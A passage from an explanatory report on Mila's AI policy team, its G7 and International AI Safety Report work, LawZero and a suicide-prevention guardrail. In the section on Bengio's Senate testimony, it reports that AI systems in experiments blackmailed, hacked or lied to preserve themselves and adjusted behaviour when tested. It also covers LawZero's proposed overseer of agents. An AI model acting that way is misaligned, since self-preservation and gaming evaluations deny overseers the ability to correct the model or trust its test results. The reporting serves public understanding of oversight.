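The AI version has three tiers, like a traffic light, which determine when one country's findings can satisfy the other's requirements. Mila's summary doesn't define the colours. If they have their usual meanings, the model might work as follows for a British system that forecasts electricity demand, which British evaluators have tested and a grid operator in Quebec wants to buy:

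- **Green: Canada accepts the British findings.** The operator uses the forecasts only in long-term planning reports that engineers check. Mistakes would be fairly cheap and easy to catch, and the British tests covered the same use.
- **Amber: Canada accepts some findings and adds its own tests.** The operator now uses the system to decide each day how much power to generate. The British cybersecurity tests still apply, but most Quebec homes have electric heating, so demand jumps in very cold weather. Canadian evaluators would need to test the forecasts under those conditions.
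- **Red: Canada does its own full evaluation.** The operator wants the system to cut power to whole districts during shortages, without asking anyone. A mistake could leave thousands of people without heat in January. The British results might help the Canadian evaluators plan their work, but could not replace it.

Canada could still refuse the system in the green case, since each country would keep control of its decisions under the model. But that control would mean little if Canadian officials couldn't tell a good British test from a poor one. The model depends on each country being able to run tests the other trusts and to judge the tests it receives.

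Britain seems better prepared for this. Its AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, and the technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But the more than 12,000 people who work in AI assurance in Britain have no professional body or agreed standard of competence, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

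A central part of Canada's AI safety institute is a $27 million research programme that CIFAR runs in close collaboration with Mila, Amii and Vector, according to Brooks (2024). Research money can build expertise, but it does not by itself provide a permanent staff of testers whom power companies can call on. The institute has also promised $1 million to its British counterpart for joint research, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart for research collaboration*. At first, then, Canada would probably accept more British findings than Britain would accept Canadian ones. Mila has an interest in the outcome because its researchers could benefit if Canada expanded its testing.

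The comparison with aviation is imperfect in two ways. Aircraft designs change slowly, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few months, and an evaluation of one version may not hold for the next. Canada's provinces regulate most of its electricity industry, so an agreement between the Canadian and British governments would not automatically bind a regulator in Quebec.

The idea of recognising another body's AI evaluations had already appeared in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025), which suggested something similar for the EU's AI Office and the British institute. Canada and Britain had also agreed on staff secondments, access to computing power and joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). Mila and CETaS went further than that agreement, because sharing expertise does not commit either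 country to accepting the other's evaluation results. It is unclear whether either government has taken up their proposal.

### The G7 report on small firms

Mila's influence is much easier to see in its work for Canada's 2025 G7 presidency. The federal industry department asked Mila, Vector and Amii to help prepare a session on AI in small and medium-sized businesses. Camilo Guerrero was the report's lead writer, and its acknowledged contributors include Jahn, Sally Guy, Henri Vilandré and Noah Oder. The federal government supported the work through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy.

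*Artificial intelligence adoption by small- and medium-sized enterprises* (Guerrero, 2025) draws on published data, five expert interviews, case studies from each G7 country and the institutes' own experience with companies. Guerrero describes moving beyond experiments as the main problem. In one international survey he cites, 98% of companies were experimenting with AI, but only 26% had moved past pilot projects and 4% were using it at scale. Small firms often lack money, skilled staff and usable data. Guerrero found that ready-made tools, practical training and narrow, clearly defined uses helped.

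The G7's *The SME AI Adoption Blueprint* followed in December 2025 and cites the institutes' report as a source of data on AI adoption. It also includes Guerrero's sentence that "smaller firms face notable disadvantages in AI adoption compared to larger firms", with "companies" in place of "firms". Several of its short descriptions of what businesses need, including those on data and staff skills, match Guerrero's almost word for word. He had compiled his from existing frameworks, including one from Boston Consulting Group.

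Mila says only that the report "informed" the blueprint, a modest claim given the text they share. The report's influence is clearest in the blueprint's description of the problem. The blueprint's system for sorting companies by how they use AI came from a separate paper, the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*. Canada has since listed $174 million over three years for AI adoption programmes among its G7 measures, according to ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*. There is little basis for crediting the institutes' report with that money, since G7 leaders had already made small firms a priority.

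### Conferences and personal appointments

In February 2024 Mila hosted an international conference called Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI. Researchers in machine learning, law and the social sciences met with campaigners and policymakers to discuss how to build human rights into AI governance. The subject was close to Prud'homme's interests, but Mila's summary does not list the event's organisers or outcomes.

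In April 2025, Prud'homme took part in a conference in Singapore on AI safety research. The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing AI's risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. A large group produced it, and it is unclear what Prud'homme contributed to the text.

The GPAI guide can more reasonably be described as the team's work, because a member of Mila's policy staff prepared it. Publications by expert networks are not the team's work just because Prud'homme personally holds seats in those networks.

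## Links to Yoshua Bengio's safety work

Bengio's agenda is separate from the policy team's, and he has some policy staff of his own. He set out that agenda most recently before a Senate committee. His positions are easy to mistake for the team's because both he and the team talk to governments about AI from inside Mila.

### Bengio's agenda

On March 12, 2026, Bengio told senators that AI companies did not know how to stop their systems from pursuing goals that conflict with people's instructions. In experiments, he said, AI systems had shown they would blackmail, hack computers or lie to preserve themselves. The most advanced models also seemed to know when they were being tested and adjusted their behavior to pass, which makes good test results less reassuring. His testimony, in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), also covered misuse by criminals and the power that a few companies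 or countries could gain by controlling the best systems.

The first of these dangers is greatest with agents, AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight. A chatbot that lies can mislead its user, but an agent with access to a company's computers can also act on whatever goal made it lie.

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, a planned system designed to understand the world and answer questions truthfully without taking actions of its own. LawZero wants to use such systems to speed up scientific discovery, study AI's risks and oversee AI agents. To oversee an agent, the system might estimate how likely the agent's next step is to hurt someone, and ordinary software could block the step if the risk is too high.

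A second agent could do the same job, but it might have goals of its own. Bengio told senators that today's models can often foresee that a conversation will harm a vulnerable person, but continue it because they also have the goal of pleasing the user. So he thinks an overseer must make good predictions and have no hidden aims that could affect how it uses them. He ruled out relying on human overseers because AI systems work too fast and on too large a scale.

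LawZero still has to show that it can build a system able to judge the strongest agents without picking up goals during training. Even if it succeeds, Bengio said, people could abuse the power that a reliable AI gave them. He therefore wants laws and treaties as well as research, and this is where his work comes closest to the policy team's.

### The International AI Safety Report

Prud'homme's best-documented link to Bengio's safety work is the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned Bengio to produce it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but it doesn't recommend policies.

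The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Prud'homme in the secretariat, along with Jonathan Barry of Mila and eight people from Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Prud'homme has the same role in the first Key Update, a shorter report published in October 2025, in the second Key Update a month later, and in the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). By then Mila had five people in the secretariat: Prud'homme, Barry, Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse and Cassidy MacNeil.

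The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the secretariat's duties. Besides general administration, its members:

- handled the recruitment of writers and advised Bengio on whom to choose;
- worked with governments to form an advisory panel of national nominees;
- convened the panel, collected its comments and coordinated the resulting edits;
- advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers.

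They also helped settle disputes. If two countries' nominees disagreed about a passage on cyberattacks, for instance, the secretariat and Bengio would look for wording that both could accept. If they found none, Bengio would decide, and a nominee who still disagreed could ask for a footnote.

This gave the secretariat some influence, since advice on who should write a report can affect what goes into it. But Bengio had the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording, and in both full editions he and the writers had full discretion over the content. Prud'homme should not get credit for the scientific findings, even though Mila's website lists the reports under his publications.

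The British government wrote these rules for the first report. Its notice about them lists no revisions up to July 2025, so they are probably a fair guide to the later editions. They don't specify how the work was divided between London and Montreal. Britain's institute hosted the secretariat, so its staff may have done most of the work with other governments, while Mila's staff supported Bengio. At least two of the five Mila members work in his office.

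Other people at Mila worked on the content of the International AI Safety Report. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first edition and Danielle Goldfarb was in its writing group, while Shalaleh Rismani was a core writer of the second. Mila listed "chairing" the first edition among its own achievements in its impact report, although Britain had appointed Bengio, rather than the institute, to chair it.

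### The change of scientific director and LawZero

Bengio stepped down as scientific director on March 28, 2025. Hemmadi reported that Bengio left the post to launch LawZero. Mila's announcement (2025) did not mention LawZero, which had not yet launched, but in it Bengio said that his new research on AI safety was hard to combine with the director's administrative duties. He remained a professor at Mila and a member of its scientific council, and continued to supervise dozens of graduate students.

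Mila incubated LawZero and then became its "operating partner", a term that Mila's impact report does not define. Mila also raised nearly $2 million in donations over the year for Bengio's work on AI safety, public policy and risk reduction. It is unclear whether any of the donations went to LawZero or to Prud'homme's team.

Justine Gauthier, Mila's general counsel and head of AI governance, also moved to LawZero, but her work at Mila may have been separate from the policy team's. One version of Mila's *Directory* lists a "Legal Affairs and AI Governance" department, which matches her titles, and a separate "Public Policy, Society and Global Affairs" department, which matches Prud'homme's title in April 2024. The "AI Governance Team" that helped write the guide for Quebec's higher-education ministry could therefore have been part of the legal department. However, Prud'homme's portfolio also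 included AI governance in 2024, and it is unclear how he and Gauthier divided that work or who took over her share.

Mila still lists Bengio's own policy staff. Its page *Jonathan Barry* gives Barry's title as "Director of Policy, Office of Professor Bengio". He previously advised two Canadian prime ministers and two defence ministers, and has worked on AI initiatives at the UN and the World Economic Forum. So Barry, rather than the policy advisers who organise Mila's roundtables, may well brief Bengio for meetings with ministers.

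Barry and those advisers may still have the same boss. MacNeil is operations lead of "Professor Bengio's Office, Public Policy and Global Affairs", according to Mila's *Cassidy MacNeil*. The second half of that title is almost identical to Prud'homme's title in January 2026. If Bengio's office is part of Prud'homme's department, Prud'homme oversees the people who help Bengio deal with governments. But one job title is weak evidence for that, and Barry's title mentions only the office.

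Some of the communications work is shared too. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the Report, lists Mila's media desk as a contact alongside the British government's. Reporters asking about Bengio's work on the Report can therefore reach Mila's press office, which may be one reason they credit his work to the institute.

### The AI Safety Studio

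Mila continued some safety work without Bengio. Four months after LawZero's launch, Mila (2025) announced the AI Safety Studio, led by Simona Gandrabur. The studio builds practical tools, and its first project is about chatbots and suicide among young people. Gandrabur proposed that subject after joining Mila in the summer of 2025, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. The idea does not seem to have come from Bengio or the policy team.

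The studio has three priorities. It develops guardrails, which are separate programs that catch harmful chatbot replies. It designs tests that cover whole conversations, because a chatbot that responds safely to one message may still respond unsafely after fifty. It also researches how to make language models follow human values.

In March 2026, Mila held a week-long hackathon on chatbot safety with Bell Canada, the computing company Buzz HPC and Kids Help Phone, a support service for young people. On July 9, Mila released the studio's first tool, the Suicide Prevention Guardrail, with ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free online safety software.

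The guardrail is a small language model that sorts text into categories instead of writing it. It checks each reply from a chatbot and flags those that could encourage suicide or respond carelessly to a young person at risk. The developer can then block the reply or direct the user to help. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* explains that the model can run on an ordinary processor at very low cost, so even a small company could afford it.

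The guardrail's main weakness is that it checks one reply at a time. A chatbot's promise to keep a secret looks harmless by itself, but not if the user has just said they plan to die. Mila (2026) called the tool an early version and said future versions should consider longer conversations and what users write. The announcement gave no error rates, so developers could not tell from it how many dangerous replies the guardrail would miss.

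Like LawZero's planned system, the guardrail checks another system's output and takes no actions of its own. But the studio's tool looks for one known kind of harm in text, while LawZero wants to judge the actions of agents that may be trying to deceive their overseers, which is a much harder problem.

Mila has not said whether Gandrabur reports to Prud'homme. In its impact report, Mila describes the studios under "AI Adoption & Innovation" and the policy fellowship and the UN paper under "Governance & Global Reach". That makes it more likely that the studio belongs to another vice-president, perhaps the one for AI solutions and technology.

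The studio and the policy team work together. Isadora Hellegren of the policy team opened an event, described in Mila's *Mental Health & AI Chatbots*, at which Gandrabur explained technical safeguards and Mila policy fellow Helen Hayes spoke about legislation. Hayes argues in *Designing Safer AI Chatbots* that Canada's federal privacy law for businesses does not cover information a company infers about someone. If a chatbot's developer deduces from a teenager's messages that she is depressed, the resulting profile would fall outside the law. A guardrail can't fix this, because the chatbot may build the profile without writing a harmful reply.

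### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Mila's links to Canada's federal AI safety institute mostly do not involve the policy team. Catherine Régis, the Mila law professor who edited the UNESCO book with Prud'homme, co-chairs the institute's research programme at CIFAR. The institute also seems to be paying for the Mila studio's work on chatbots, although Mila credited the money to the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", which is probably a mistaken name for the same body. Neither link is evidence that Prud'homme's staff have a role.

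### How far the agendas match

Bengio testified to the Senate as an individual, and several of his demands were stricter than anything the policy team is known to have proposed. He wanted companies to assess their models' risks and document how they manage those risks, and cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law as examples to follow. He also said that a regulator should be able to stop a dangerous project, and that companies should not be allowed to release their systems unless they could give strong scientific assurances of safety.

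He also wanted the law to make clear when companies are liable for harm their AI causes. He said insurers were already removing AI from their standard policies, so companies facing lawsuits would need separate cover, which would give them a financial reason to be careful.

Canada is too small to achieve much of this alone, since American companies could withhold their products. Bengio therefore proposed to senators an alliance of about a dozen countries, such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and other European states, which would agree on rules and develop safe AI together without waiting for the United States or China.

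Mila's priorities extend beyond safety. The eight areas of impact in its 2025 report include trustworthy models and global diplomacy, but also economic prosperity, sustainable technology and broader participation in AI. Larochelle wants to maintain the quality of Mila's research, help its academics commercialise their work and support new companies, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. He said he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely. Mila's adoption programmes included 382 projects and other engagements with 227 organisations in one financial year.

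Adoption and safety can support each other. Bengio told senators that unmanaged risks were limiting people's trust in AI and therefore its safe adoption, and Gandrabur made much the same case for the studio. The goals conflict when a useful system fails a safety test or nobody can test it well enough. Bengio would then keep it off the market. It is less clear what Mila would do, because its adoption advice is mostly about using products already on sale.

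The policy team arguably carries Bengio's agenda to governments. Prud'homme has been in the Safety Report's secretariat since the first full edition, and Bengio's office may be part of his department. The team's proposals on AI assurance and the UN panel would also give governments better evidence about AI's risks. Bengio told a senator that the public service did not have enough expertise to enforce testing rules, and the team's courses and advisory sessions are a small attempt to change that.

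But most of the team's own work is on other subjects. It has published reports on gender equality, cultural data and AI in small businesses, none of which depends on Bengio's fears about agents. Inclusion is also part of the team's organisation, as Mila's *Directory* lists a project manager for the AI4Good Lab, the programme for women and gender-diverse people, in a department called "Public Policy and Inclusion". The first view therefore fits Prud'homme and Bengio's office better than it fits the rest of the team.

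The two agendas have also diverged within the Safety Report. The first edition covered bias, privacy and copyright as well as dangers such as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues dropped those three subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, partly because the UN panel would examine broader concerns. Bias and copyright are central to the team's work on equality and culture, so the review Prud'homme helps to run no longer covers much of what his staff write about.
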